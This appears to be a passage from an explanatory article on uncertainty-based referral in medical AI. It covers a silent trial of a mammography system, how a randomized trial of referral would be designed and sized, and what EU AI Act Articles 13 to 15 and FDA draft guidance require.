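Live use has also confirmed the concern about thresholds. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, published in 2026, evaluated a Google system on 115,973 stored mammograms and then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases, without letting it affect patients' care. The new cases differed enough from the stored ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold. A silent trial like this reveals such problems before anyone relies on the system's referrals.

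To find out whether referral reduces harm, researchers would have to randomly assign patients or clinics to one of three arrangements. In the first, people would handle every case. In the second, the model would settle its confident cases and refer the rest to a person. In the third, it would refer the same number of cases, chosen at random. Comparing the second and third would separate the value of the uncertainty estimate from the value of extra human review. To learn whether an ensemble is worth the extra computation, researchers would have some clinics rank cases by a single network's probability and others by ensemble disagreement.

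The trial would have to count serious errors on all patients, including those whose cases were not sent to a person, and report them separately for each group of patients. In cancer screening, that means following women for years to find the cancers that screening missed. If screening misses 2 cancers per 1,000 women, researchers would need about 176,000 women in each arm of the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.6 per 1,000. A trial would be easier where errors are more common or are discovered sooner.

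### What regulators ask for

The EU AI Act's requirements for developers of high-risk systems will apply whether or not such trials take place. They now start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that may affect it. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. None of the three requires an uncertainty estimate for each prediction. Referring only the uncertain cases to a doctor does not automatically satisfy Article 14, because the doctor does not oversee the confident ones.

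The US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers test performance on relevant groups of patients, report it with confidence intervals, and plan how to monitor the device after release. Those intervals describe uncertainty about the device's average accuracy, so a device with a very narrow interval can still give no warning when it is wrong about a particular patient.
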